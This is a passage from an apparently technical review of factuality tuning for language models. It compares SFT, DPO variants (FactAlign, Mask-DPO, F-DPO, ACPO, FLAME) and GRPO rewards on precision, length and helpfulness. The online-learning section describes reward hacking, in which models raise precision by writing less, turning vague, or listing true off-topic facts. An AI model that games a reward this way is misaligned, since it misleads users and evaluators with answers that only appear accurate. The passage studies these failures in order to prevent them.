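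The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the team stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had picked up few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorized everything, and the unknown facts did real damage. A simple linear formula fits the results well:

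accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known share) − 8.3 × (unknown share)

The known share is the fraction of the whole training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and the unknown share is the fraction made up of unknown facts it has learned. If half the set is known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything about 36.4%. In a run on unknown facts alone, the model also lost existing knowledge, and its accuracy on the facts it had known best fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

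Training on facts that the model got right only some of the time gave higher accuracy (43.6%) than training on facts that it always got right (40.5%).

These experiments support the explanation for SFT, but they mostly test answers of a word or two, and Gekhman and colleagues leave DPO to future work. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) similarly notes that earlier studies mainly used short questions and mixed several types of knowledge in training. It also cites a 2025 result by Sun and colleagues that suggests a second mechanism. After a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

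More recent results show that training on poorly known facts doesn't always do harm. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to push models toward true answers they rarely gave and away from false ones they gave readily. Plain DPO lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, from 23.7% to 15.7%, but raised it from 27.6% to 54.4% on a second set, built from Wikidata. Two Qwen3 models also lost accuracy on PopQA and gained it on the Wikidata set.

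Adding an ordinary next-token loss on the true statements raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 50.2% and 64.7%. Liu and colleagues argue that when a true answer is very unlikely, DPO mostly makes the false answer less likely instead of making the true one more likely. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. Some of the harm that people attribute to unfamiliar facts may therefore come from the DPO loss.

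### Pairs whose answers come from different sources

Also, in the harmful FLAME pairs, the preferred answer always came from a model given documents and the rejected one from a model without them. The trained model can then lower the loss by copying whatever distinguishes the preferred answers, such as a higher density of names and dates, whether or not the details are right.

In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preference pairs from three sources, using their own variant of DPO, and tested each version on 177 questions. The ANAH-v2 checker counted correct and incorrect sentences, and FActScore provided a second measure of factuality.

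| Source of the pairs | Correct / incorrect sentences | Share correct | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 461 / 476 | 49.2% | 19.4 |
| The model's own answers | 548 / 161 | 77.5% | 25.6 |
| Answers from another model, InternLM2-7B | 419 / 297 | 59.4% | 21.3 |
| Own answers, with a document for the preferred one only | 877 / 1,347 | 39.4% | 16.2 |

InternLM2's answers presumably also contained facts that Llama didn't know, yet training on them helped. Both answers in each of those pairs came from the same model under the same conditions, so they differed mainly in accuracy. Only the pairs in which just one answer had a document did harm, and training on them more than doubled the length of the answers. The FLAME model's answers also got longer, going from about 37 claims per biography to 48.

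So mismatched pairs probably caused much of the damage in FLAME, and unfamiliar facts the rest. Separating the two causes would require pairs in which both answers are retrieval-assisted and ranked by accuracy, which neither team tried. Either way, the practical advice is to sample both answers from the model being tuned, with the same prompt.

### Three ways to handle errors in the preferred answer

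A model's own best answer usually contains false claims, and plain DPO makes the whole answer more likely, including those claims. Three newer methods use more detailed labels or correct the order of the pairs.

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, label each sentence separately. They build on Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a loss that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer and no pairs. Their sentence-level version, fKTO, treats each sentence s as a reply to the prompt x plus all earlier sentences. Let r be the sentence's log-ratio,

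r = log [π(s | x, earlier sentences) / π_ref(s | x, earlier sentences)]

Apart from constant weights, the loss for the sentence is

1 − σ(β(r − z)) if the reference source supports every claim in it

1 − σ(β(z − r)) otherwise

where z is a baseline that measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model on average. Training raises the probability of supported sentences and lowers that of the others, whichever answer they appear in. The full method, FactAlign, adds fKTO at double weight to an ordinary KTO loss on whole answers, which counts an answer as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75.

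Mask-DPO, the method of Gu and colleagues, keeps the pairs but leaves some sentences out of the loss. ANAH-v2 marks each sentence as correct or not, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences form the pair. The loss is

L = −average of log σ(β M_w − β M_l)

M_w is the sum of the log-ratios of only the correct sentences in the preferred answer, and M_l is the sum of the log-ratios of only the incorrect sentences in the rejected answer.

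F-DPO doesn't look at single sentences. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, start from an existing collection of preference pairs, in which the judges may have preferred a confident falsehood to a plain truth. GPT-4o-mini gives each answer a label h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains any error. If the preferred answer has an error and the rejected one doesn't, the method swaps them. It then uses the loss

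L = −average of log σ( β (m − λΔh) )

where m is the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer has an error and 0 otherwise, and the margin λ is 100 in the main experiments.

The margin keeps pairs that differ in factuality contributing strongly to training. In the earlier example with log-ratios of +2 and −3, plain DPO gave the labeled preference a probability of 0.62. The margin lowers this to σ(0.1 × (5 − 100)) = σ(−9.5), or less than 0.0001, so the pair's weight in the gradient stays near its maximum until m gets close to 100.

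The table uses an invented pair of biographies to show how the methods differ. "Up" means the loss directly raises the sentence's probability. The fKTO column leaves out FactAlign's loss on whole answers.

| Sentence | Plain DPO | fKTO | Mask-DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preferred answer** | | | | |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. (true) | up | up | up | up |
| She moved to Paris to study. (true) | up | up | up | up |
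| She and her husband discovered polonium. (true) | up | up | up | up |
| She won three Nobel Prizes. (false) | up | down | left out | up |
| **Rejected answer** | | | | |
| Marie Curie was born in Kraków. (false) | down | down | down | down |
| She studied physics in Paris. (true) | down | up | left out | down |
| She discovered uranium. (false) | down | down | down | down |
| She died in 1944. (false) | down | down | down | down |

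F-DPO works the same as plain DPO here because both biographies contain an error, so both get the label 1 and Δh is 0. If the original judges had preferred the second biography, F-DPO would even keep it as the winner. If the number of Nobel Prizes in the first biography were corrected to two, that biography would get the label 0. F-DPO would then rank it first whatever the judges thought, but would still lower the probability of the true sentence about studying physics.

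Long answers nearly always contain some error, and F-DPO gives a biography with one false claim the same label as one with twenty. Its two corrections would therefore rarely apply to a pair of long biographies. FactAlign's loss on whole answers would make a biography with only four claims less likely, even if all four were true, because an answer that short can't reach an F1@100 of 0.75.

### How much each method gained

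Huang and Chen tested FactAlign on LongFact. They scored the answers with the same kind of checker that had labeled the training data, GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia. Their main model was Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. After three rounds of training, each on fresh answers, its F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5, but its precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. The number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135, so the number of unsupported claims per answer rose from about 15 to about 28.

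Llama-3-8B did better. Its precision rose from 71.9% to 78.5%, and its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29 per answer. Its FActScore on biographies rose from 55.0 to 62.8.

After one round, Gemma-2B's precision was 78.4% with the sentence-level loss (fKTO) and 73.3% without it. The SFT model's precision was 77.4%, so training on whole answers alone lowered precision. Huang and Chen also needed general preference data to prevent overfitting. Without it, the model often repeated itself and precision fell to 65.7%.

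Mask-DPO's measured gain over plain DPO depends heavily on the judge. On the 177 test questions, Mask-DPO scored 77.5% and plain DPO 68.4% with ANAH-v2 as the judge, a lead of 9 points. With FActScore, they scored 25.6 and 23.4, a lead of 2. The 2-point lead is the safer estimate because Mask-DPO also used ANAH-v2 to select its training pairs and the sentences to leave out of the loss, and ANAH-v2 was itself trained on questions of this kind.

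Gu and colleagues also report that Mask-DPO beat FactTune, the method of Tian and colleagues, by 77.5% to 56.8%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because FactTune chose its preference pairs with a different checker, FActScore instead of ANAH-v2. Plain DPO reached 68.4% with ANAH-v2's pairs, so more than half of Mask-DPO's lead came from the checker and the rest from its new loss.

Chaduvula and colleagues tested F-DPO on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They measured a hallucination rate, the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. For Qwen3-8B, F-DPO lowered the rate from 42.4% to 8.4%, while plain DPO lowered it to 30.2%. For Qwen2.5-14B, F-DPO lowered it from 7.2% to 0.8%, while plain DPO raised it to 8.0%. Gemma-2-2B got slightly worse with F-DPO, from 9.8% to 11.6%, although the abstract reports consistent improvements over the untuned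 models.

Swapping and the margin both helped reduce false claims. On Qwen2.5-14B, swapping alone brought the rate to 3.6% and the margin alone brought it to 3.2%. On Gemma-2-9B, swapping alone worked about as well as the two together.

F-DPO's numbers are the hardest to interpret. GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded the results, without looking anything up. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out errors that the judge and the tuned model share. Many of the rejected answers were also correct answers that a language model had rewritten to include two or three subtle errors, which may differ from the errors that models make on their own.

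No experiment here compares the three methods on the same model with the same judge, so we can't rank them. FactAlign and Mask-DPO both found that labeling sentences works better than labeling whole answers. They are also better supported for long answers, because the F-DPO tests did not count claims.

### Transfer to other topics and tests

FactTune transferred poorly between biographies and medical questions, but FactAlign also helped on topics outside its training data. Huang and Chen trained FactAlign on 19 of LongFact's 38 topics and compared it with a model tuned only on general preference data. FactAlign's F1@100 was 7 points higher on the training topics (76.5 against 69.5) and 4 points higher on the other 19 (72.2 against 68.2).

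Gu and colleagues tested Mask-DPO only on topics absent from its training data, so all of its gains reflect some transfer to new topics. The variety of topics mattered more than the number of questions per topic. Training on one question from each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%, while training on three questions from each of 894 topics, the same total, gave 65.0%.

Gu and colleagues also split the training topics into a half closer to the test topics and a half farther away. When they measured closeness with Llama-3.1-8B's own internal representations, training that model on the nearer half gave a score 4.5 points higher. With representations from other models, the difference was less than a point, about the same as for a random split. They conclude that each model relates topics in its own way and that tuning on one topic also affects those the model treats as related. The same test on InternLM2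 gave a difference of only 2.4 points, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Biographies differed more from Mask-DPO's training questions. On them, Mask-DPO raised FActScore from 30.3 to 39.4, close to the 40.5 of the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, but reduced the number of correct claims per biography from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune scored almost as high, at 38.0, with 15.9 correct claims per biography, so it's debatable which method produced better biographies.

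F-DPO's gains largely disappeared on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions. None of the seven models' factuality scores changed by more than 0.16 on the ten-point scale. Six of the seven had hallucination rates below 5% before tuning, which left little room for improvement. But the rate for Qwen3-8B, which had the most impressive gain on the original test, rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

Results are mixed on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2 70B, adding factuality pairs to ordinary DPO increased the answers' word overlap with the reference answers, as measured by both BLEU and ROUGE. But DPO beat SFT alone on only one of the two measures, probably because it made the answers longer.

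Chaduvula and colleagues report that F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at picking the single correct option from 50.0% to 58.5%, while plain DPO lowered it to 47.2%. These figures warrant some caution because two different multiple-choice scores are identical in every row of the results, which looks like a mistake. After F-DPO, the answers the model wrote itself overlapped slightly less with the reference answers.

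## What happens to precision, length and detail after tuning?

Higher precision can mean fewer false claims, more true ones or just a shorter answer, and telling these apart requires counting claims. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues compared untuned Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B with versions tuned by either FactAlign, which trains on a fact-checker's verdicts, or their own method, ACPO, which favors sentences that recur across a model's answers. They report precision and the total number of claims. Multiplying the two gives the approximate number of supported claims per answer, and subtracting that from the total gives the unsupported ones. Both counts are shown here, with precision in parentheses.

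| Model and test | Untuned | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, LongFact | 70 / 20 (78.0%) | 92 / 21 (81.2%) | 60 / 11 (84.6%) |
| Phi-3, biographies | 37 / 52 (41.7%) | 48 / 53 (47.1%) | 35 / 32 (51.8%) |
| Llama-3, LongFact | 97 / 24 (79.8%) | 100 / 20 (83.3%) | 118 / 26 (82.1%) |
| Llama-3, biographies | 34 / 27 (55.9%) | 32 / 24 (57.1%) | 39 / 29 (58.0%) |

Both methods raised precision in all four rows, but in different ways. ACPO removed about 19 unsupported claims from Phi-3's biographies and only two supported ones. On LongFact it removed about nine unsupported claims but also ten supported ones, a much worse trade-off. Llama-3 made slightly more unsupported claims after ACPO, and its precision rose only because it added even more supported ones.

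FactAlign made Phi-3's answers more detailed, while ACPO made them less detailed, so factuality tuning doesn't consistently shorten answers. The effect depends on which answers are labeled as better in the training data and how the loss accounts for their length.

### How training on accuracy can teach brevity

Accurate answers in a preference set are often shorter, because models tend to start with their highest-confidence claims. Adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision only if the claim's chance of being true is higher than the answer's current precision. Suppose 16 of an answer's 20 claims are true, a precision of 80%. Adding a claim with a 60% chance of being true lowers the expected precision to 79%.

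ACPO's pairs show that this tendency has exceptions. Phi-3's preferred answers were shorter on average than its rejected ones (307 against 327; the paper gives no unit), while Llama-3's were longer (478 against 457). Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues attribute the difference to Phi-3 being less consistent. Its answers contained three lone sentences for every group of matching ones, compared with 1.8 for Llama-3. ACPO subtracts a point for each lone sentence, so a long answer from Phi-3 loses many points.

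DPO can pick up such a difference in length because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens. The log-ratio in the DPO loss is therefore a sum:

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = sum over t = 1 to T of log [π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens)]

where y_t is the answer's t-th token and T is the number of tokens. Take a pair in which the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 300. Suppose training makes every token in both answers about 2% less likely, a log-ratio of −0.02 per token. The totals are −4 and −6, so with β at 0.1 the margin is +0.2 and the loss falls. The model has learned nothing about which claims are true. It has only become less inclined to keep writing.

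*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the more familiar case, in which preferred answers are longer. It argues that summing over tokens overstates the reward for a long preferred answer and understates it for a short one, so DPO learns more from the long ones. That inference is debatable, because DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, but a longer answer also contributes more tokens to each update.

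Small differences in length between preferred and rejected answers can become large ones after tuning. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in a dialogue set, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. The figures for ACPO fit this pattern, though the changes were smaller. Phi-3's preferred answers were 6% shorter than the rejected ones, and the tuned model made 22% to 24% fewer claims. Llama-3's preferred answers were 5% longer, and the tuned model made 11% to 19% more claims.

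One of several corrections, from Park and colleagues, adds a term α(|y_w| − |y_l|) inside the σ of the DPO loss, where |y| is the length in tokens. This gives more weight to pairs whose preferred answer is shorter. In their tests it kept answers close to the length of the SFT model's, and at equal length it improved win rates (how often a judge, here GPT-4, prefers the model's answer) by up to about 20% over plain DPO. But because the term penalizes length, it would shorten answers even further when the preferred answers in factuality pairs are already shorter.

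Dividing each sum by the number of tokens works whether the loss favors longer or shorter answers. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses this version and sets β to 5 because per-token averages are much smaller than sums. Lu and colleagues instead draw the same number of tokens at random from each answer, and report improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO. FactTune, FLAME and ACPO used the plain sum, so the loss may explain part of their changes in length.

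### Does brevity explain the gain in precision?

Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues tested the effect of length by changing the pairs. They widened the selection to the five best and five worst of the 30 answers to each question. They then replaced one or two of the five rejected answers with others chosen for their length. (The paper describes the direction of this change in two contradictory ways, but the average lengths settle it.)

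| Model | Rejected answers replaced | Length, preferred / rejected | LongFact: claims (precision) | Biographies: claims (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | none | 466 / 449 | 150.6 (79.6%) | 83.2 (57.3%) |
| Llama-3 | one | 466 / 461 | 140.2 (80.2%) | 73.9 (58.2%) |
| Llama-3 | two | 466 / 468 | 127.8 (81.4%) | 68.0 (59.7%) |
| Phi-3 | none | 287 / 295 | 72.5 (85.1%) | 64.3 (49.4%) |
| Phi-3 | one | 287 / 285 | 75.6 (85.4%) | 65.4 (50.5%) |
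| Phi-3 | two | 287 / 279 | 75.2 (84.9%) | 67.1 (50.6%) |

For Llama-3, closing a 17-unit length gap between preferred and rejected answers in the training data removed 15% to 18% of the claims and raised precision by about two points. This is good evidence that the length gap controls how much the model writes. The effect on Phi-3 was much weaker. Phi-3 made far fewer claims than before tuning even when its preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones, so something else was also reducing the number. This was probably the penalty for lone sentences, since Phi-3 made 99.7 claims per biography without it and 67.1 under standard ACPO. Balancing the lengths increased the number of claims only for Phi-3, although the paper states this as a general conclusion.

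The team also tuned Phi-3 on preference pairs chosen by length, without regard to accuracy. When the shortest answer was always preferred to a randomly chosen one, the resulting biographies averaged 10.6 claims with a precision of 42.8%. The untuned model, when it always picks the most likely next token, averages 85.3 claims with a precision of 42.9%, so tuning removed about seven eighths of the claims without improving precision. When the longest answer was always preferred, the biographies averaged 97.6 claims with a precision of 41.3%.

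ACPO shortened Phi-3's answers mostly by cutting unsupported claims. Before tuning, 57% of the claims in Phi-3's biographies were unsupported. If a model simply wrote less, about 57% of the claims it dropped would be unsupported, and that is what happened when tuning always favored the shortest answer. With ACPO, the net reduction was about 16 unsupported and two supported claims, so unsupported claims made up 90% of it.

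It is a little surprising that the shortest-answer rule fails, since models usually make more errors later in a biography. Perhaps the shortest of several answers differs from the others mainly in style. Shortening an answer can't make it more accurate if its opening claims are as unreliable as the rest.

### Accuracy against helpfulness in FLAME

A model that answers general questions has to be helpful as well as factual, and people tend to find detailed answers more helpful. Lin and colleagues studied the conflict between these goals in FLAME's main experiments, using Llama-2 70B. They began with SFT on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, then compared three kinds of DPO.

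Ordinary preference tuning used 18,454 pairs of answers ranked by helpfulness. The SFT model wrote four answers to each instruction and graded them on a five-point scale, and the best and worst formed a pair. Factuality-only tuning used 3,315 pairs, all for instructions that the SFT model had classified as needing facts. A fact-checking system using Wikipedia scored these answers by their share of correct claims. Lin and colleagues discarded a pair if its two answers differed by more than half a point in helpfulness, so that accuracy would be the main difference. Joint tuning drew equally on both sets.

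Each factuality cell below shows the number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, with the average length in parentheses. The paper gives no unit for length, but it is probably characters. Alpaca Fact is the 241 AlpacaEval questions that call for facts, and FAVA is 141 knowledge questions. The win rate is the share of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the ordinary DPO model's.

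| Training | Win rate (length) | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 27.1% (897) | 21.1 / 26.8 (1,221) | 16.7 / 29.0 (969) | 21.2 / 25.8 (912) |
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% (1,470) | 24.6 / 35.0 (1,494) | 22.9 / 34.6 (1,586) | 28.1 / 26.8 (1,540) |
| Factuality-only DPO | 40.8% (1,160) | 19.8 / 23.9 (1,166) | 17.5 / 19.0 (1,192) | 20.0 / 15.9 (1,104) |
| Joint DPO | 51.7% (1,474) | 23.7 / 30.3 (1,395) | 23.1 / 28.7 (1,528) | 27.1 / 23.3 (1,422) |

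Ordinary DPO lengthened the answers by 22% on biographies and by more than 60% on the other sets, and it added errors on every set. On biographies, it added 8.2 incorrect claims and only 3.5 correct ones, so most of the added claims were wrong. But on FAVA it added 6.9 correct claims and only 1.0 incorrect claim, which most readers would accept.

Lin and colleagues report that precision on FAVA fell from 54.4% to 52.9% with ordinary DPO. But when all the claims are pooled, the share that is correct rose from 45% to 51%. The reported figure is an average over answers, in which a short answer counts as much as a long one, so the two measures can move in opposite directions.

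Factuality-only DPO had the fewest errors on all three sets. Its answers were shorter than those of ordinary DPO on every set, but longer than those of the SFT model on three of the four, with biographies the exception. Its answers each contained five to eight fewer correct claims than those of ordinary DPO. Compared with the SFT model's answers, they contained about one fewer on biographies and FAVA and about one more on Alpaca Fact.

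On Alpaca Fact and FAVA, the preference-tuned model's answers were over 20% longer than the SFT model's but contained at least 20% fewer claims. One possible reason is that the SFT model sometimes got stuck in lists, which pack many claims into little text. When asked for famous actors who started on Broadway, it listed dozens of names, repeating the same few until it reached the length limit.

Tuning for factuality alone probably made Lin and colleagues' model more helpful, but by less than ordinary DPO did. Against the ordinary DPO model, the factuality-only model had a win rate of 40.8%, while the SFT model it started from had 27.1%. Lin and colleagues conclude that factuality-only tuning reduces helpfulness, which is right in comparison with ordinary DPO but probably not in comparison with the SFT model. Part of the remaining gap between the two tuned models may reflect the judge's preference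 for longer answers. Park and colleagues note that GPT-4 is known to have this preference, and the ordinary DPO model's answers were 27% longer.

The joint recipe recovered the helpfulness, winning 51.7% of comparisons. Its answers were almost exactly as long as ordinary DPO's, so length can't explain this result. It made 13% to 17% fewer errors than ordinary DPO and kept nearly all the correct claims. It still made more errors on biographies than the SFT model did (30.3 against 26.8), so it prevented only some of the errors added by helpfulness training.

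The full FLAME recipe also changes the SFT stage, using the model's own answers instead of human ones for questions that need facts. It reached a win rate of 51.2% and made more correct claims and fewer errors than the ordinary pipeline on all three sets. Its biographies averaged 25.9 correct and 28.5 incorrect claims. This is the study's best evidence that accuracy and helpfulness needn't conflict, at least at this level of performance. Meta's Llama-2-Chat 70B was the most helpful model tested, with a win rate of 66.2%, but its biographies averaged 43.6 errors.

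When Lin and colleagues built factuality pairs from all instructions, including requests for stories and opinions, rather than only from factual ones, precision on biographies rose from 45.0% to 46.8%, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. Combining helpfulness and accuracy into a single score gave about the same precision as keeping the pairs separate, and a slightly lower win rate.

FactAlign mixes general preference data with factuality data, and it didn't reduce helpfulness. Huang and Chen tested this on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10. Gemma-2B rose from 4.41 to 5.70, while Phi-3 (6.58 to 6.63) and Llama-3-8B (7.38 to 7.44) barely changed. Gemma-2B had no earlier preference training, so the general data probably accounts for a good part of its gain.

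### Plainer prose, and less about obscure people

Tuning for accuracy also changes how a model writes. Tian and colleagues found that their FactTune models wrote simpler, more direct sentences than the SFT model, with fewer casual phrases and less storytelling. GPT-4 rated answers from models trained on FActScore pairs as less conversational for 31 of 40 questions with Llama-1 and 21 of 32 with Llama-2.

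Tian and colleagues include sample biographies of the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani from before and after tuning. The SFT model began by saying he was born in Mumbai, and later gave the number of shops and factories his company had. The model trained on FActScore pairs began with his position and wealth, then said he was born in Aden, and left out the shops and factories. Tian and colleagues remark that the tuned biographies don't follow a natural chronological order. The training scores count claims one at a time, so a well-told biography scores no higher than a list of the same facts.

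It would be better if the model cut detail only where its knowledge is limited. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the ordinary DPO model wrote a detailed biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known American actress, in ten numbered points with many false claims, while the full FLAME model wrote a relatively short one. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of Ji Sung, a well-known South Korean actor. This is the hoped-for pattern, but it comes from only one pair of people, and the paper doesn't break down its claim counts by how well known the subjects are. Even the shorter biography of McAndrew dated the film *Hello, Dolly!* to 1964, five years too early.

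### When is it right to say less?

Leaving out a claim makes sense if the claim is likely to be false and a false claim would do the reader enough harm. Suppose a true claim is worth b to the reader and a false one costs c. Stating a claim that is true with probability p is then worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, so the model should state it only if

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should be at least 90% sure of the dose before stating it. For a film actor's early roles, 50% certainty might be enough. Kang and colleagues used a reward scheme with a threshold of 60%.

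The scores used in factuality tuning imply a threshold for how likely to be true a claim must be before adding it improves the score. Usually nobody chose this threshold with readers in mind. When the score is precision, the threshold is the answer's current precision. Adding a claim that is 90% likely to be true to an answer that is 95% accurate therefore lowers its expected score, however useful the claim is.

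F1@K has the opposite fault. When an answer has fewer than K supported claims, F1@K equals 2S / (T + K), where S is the number of supported claims and T the total. Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true is greater than half the current F1@K. For example, an answer with 60 supported claims out of 80 has an F1@100 of 120/180, or 0.67, so adding any claim with more than a 33% chance of being true raises its expected score, even if the claim is more likely false than true. FactAlign's training labels whole answers as good or bad by their F1@100, which may be why Gemma-2B doubled its number of claims while its precision barely changed.

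Developers can choose a balance between precision and completeness. Huang and Chen trained versions of FactAlign with some training answers labeled by precision and others by recall. Using only precision gave the most precise model, using only recall gave the most complete one, and mixtures fell along a curve between them. Developers of a medical service and a general chatbot might reasonably choose different mixtures.

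Counting claims also doesn't measure how specific they are. If a model is unsure whether Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1953 or 1955 and writes "in the 1950s", the claim is certain to be supported. Precision goes up and the number of supported claims doesn't fall, but the reader learns less. The vaguer claim may well be the honest choice, but if a tuned model had become vague about everything, neither precision nor the number of supported claims would show it.

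Another drawback of omitting claims is that readers can't see the omissions. Someone reading a short biography of an obscure actress can't tell whether few facts about her are on record or the model learned few of them. The false claims that remain are also worded as confidently as the true ones. A sentence such as "I'm not sure when she was born" would show readers what to look up, and "probably 1955" would at least warn them that the date may be wrong.

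Factuality tuning, as done in FactTune, FLAME and ACPO, does little to encourage a model to admit ignorance. DPO learns only from the answers in its data, and a model that seldom admits ignorance will seldom produce an example to prefer. The scoring doesn't reward such admissions either, because they add no supported claims. And because FActScore leaves out refusals, a model that declined to write about obscure people would score higher by answering only the easier prompts.

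Training can teach a model to reply "I don't know" if the data contains such replies to questions the model can't answer, as it did for Kang and colleagues' trivia models. This is harder in a long answer, because the model has to decide whether to include each claim. It may be able to list an actress's films correctly but not give her birthplace.

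## Can online reinforcement learning raise precision without making answers worse?

FactTune and FLAME collect all their preference pairs before DPO begins. As training goes on, the model's answers drift away from those in the pairs, and the model may start making errors that none of the pairs contain. FactAlign partly avoids this by collecting fresh answers for each of its three rounds. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers at every step, a scoring program grades them at once, and the grades determine the next change to the weights.

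Online training makes flaws in the scoring more dangerous. DPO can teach a model only what the answers in its dataset show, whereas a model in online training keeps producing new variations. If one of them gets a high score for a bad reason, training makes it more common in the next batch, where it gets a high score again.

### Learning from a group of answers

Online training for long answers usually relies on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems. For each prompt x, the model writes a group of N answers. Each answer i gets a reward R_i, and its advantage is the amount by which that reward exceeds the group's average:

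A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_N) / N

Four answers with rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 average 0.65, so their advantages are −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. Training then reduces the loss

L = −average over groups of [ sum over answers i and tokens t of min( ρ A_i, clip(ρ) A_i ) ]

ρ = π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / π_old(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

where π_old is the version of the model that wrote the answers. Answers with positive advantages become more likely and the others less likely. The clip function holds the ratio ρ close to 1, so that one batch can't change any token's probability too much. A KL penalty, left out of the formula, keeps the model near its starting point, as in the objective behind DPO.

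GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it also raises the probability of false claims in an otherwise good answer. Chen and colleagues use a version in which the size of the difference between rewards affects training, whereas a DPO pair records only which answer was better. Many other versions of GRPO divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which discards most of the information about size. In either version, the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward.

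### Higher scores for worse answers

If the reward is simply factual precision, the easiest way to raise it is to write less and keep only a few safe facts.

Rewarding a model for the share of its claims that are supported can also make its answers vaguer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with this reward began to replace informative details with broad statements that were trivially true.

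A model can also raise its precision by stating true facts about something else. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but nearly useless to anyone who wanted to know about Wildes. A reward for detail doesn't prevent this kind of answer and may encourage it.

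### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which Chen and colleagues first released in 2025 and revised in July 2026, tries to close all three routes with the reward

R = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

S is the number of supported claims and T the total number, both counted by VeriScore. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

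The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. It also helps by making the reward favor longer answers when precision is equal, even without the detail term. With no false claims, an answer with one true claim scores 1/2, while an answer with 30 scores 30/31.

The judge is the original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It writes its own answer to the question, then decides which of the two is better. It is instructed to ignore length and not to check facts.

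Suppose the model writes two answers to the question about Wildes. The first stays on topic and makes 25 claims, 22 of them supported, and the judge prefers it to the original model's answer. The second is mostly about immigration law and makes 40 claims, 38 of them supported, but the judge does not prefer it. With natural logarithms, these invented answers get the following rewards:

| Weights | On-topic answer | Off-topic answer |
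|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 0.846 | 0.927 |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0 | 0.878 | 0.963 |
| λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | 0.946 | 0.927 |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 0.978 | 0.963 |
| λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 1.260 | 1.293 |

The off-topic answer scores higher on precision alone, and a small reward for detail widens its lead. The relevance bonus puts the on-topic answer ahead, but raising λ to 0.1 gives the off-topic answer the higher score again because it has more supported claims. The bonus is worth only about ten points of precision, so an off-topic answer with a precision lead larger than that would score higher even with λ at 0.

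Online training also needs a fast checker. With four answers to each of about 4,000 prompts, the run requires about 16,000 checks. At two minutes per answer, checking them one after another would take 22 days. Chen and colleagues send all of an answer's sentences to the claim extractor at once, run the web searches simultaneously, and verify all the claims in one batch. Each answer then takes under five seconds to check, and the whole set takes less than a day.

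### Precision, detail and win rate after GRPO

The training prompts are questions that Llama 4 wrote to resemble both real user requests and LongFact questions. Before DPO or GRPO, the model goes through SFT on its own most precise answers, which include written-out reasoning. The table gives averages over six sets of long-answer questions. Detail is again the number of supported claims, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

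| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Precision | Detail | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
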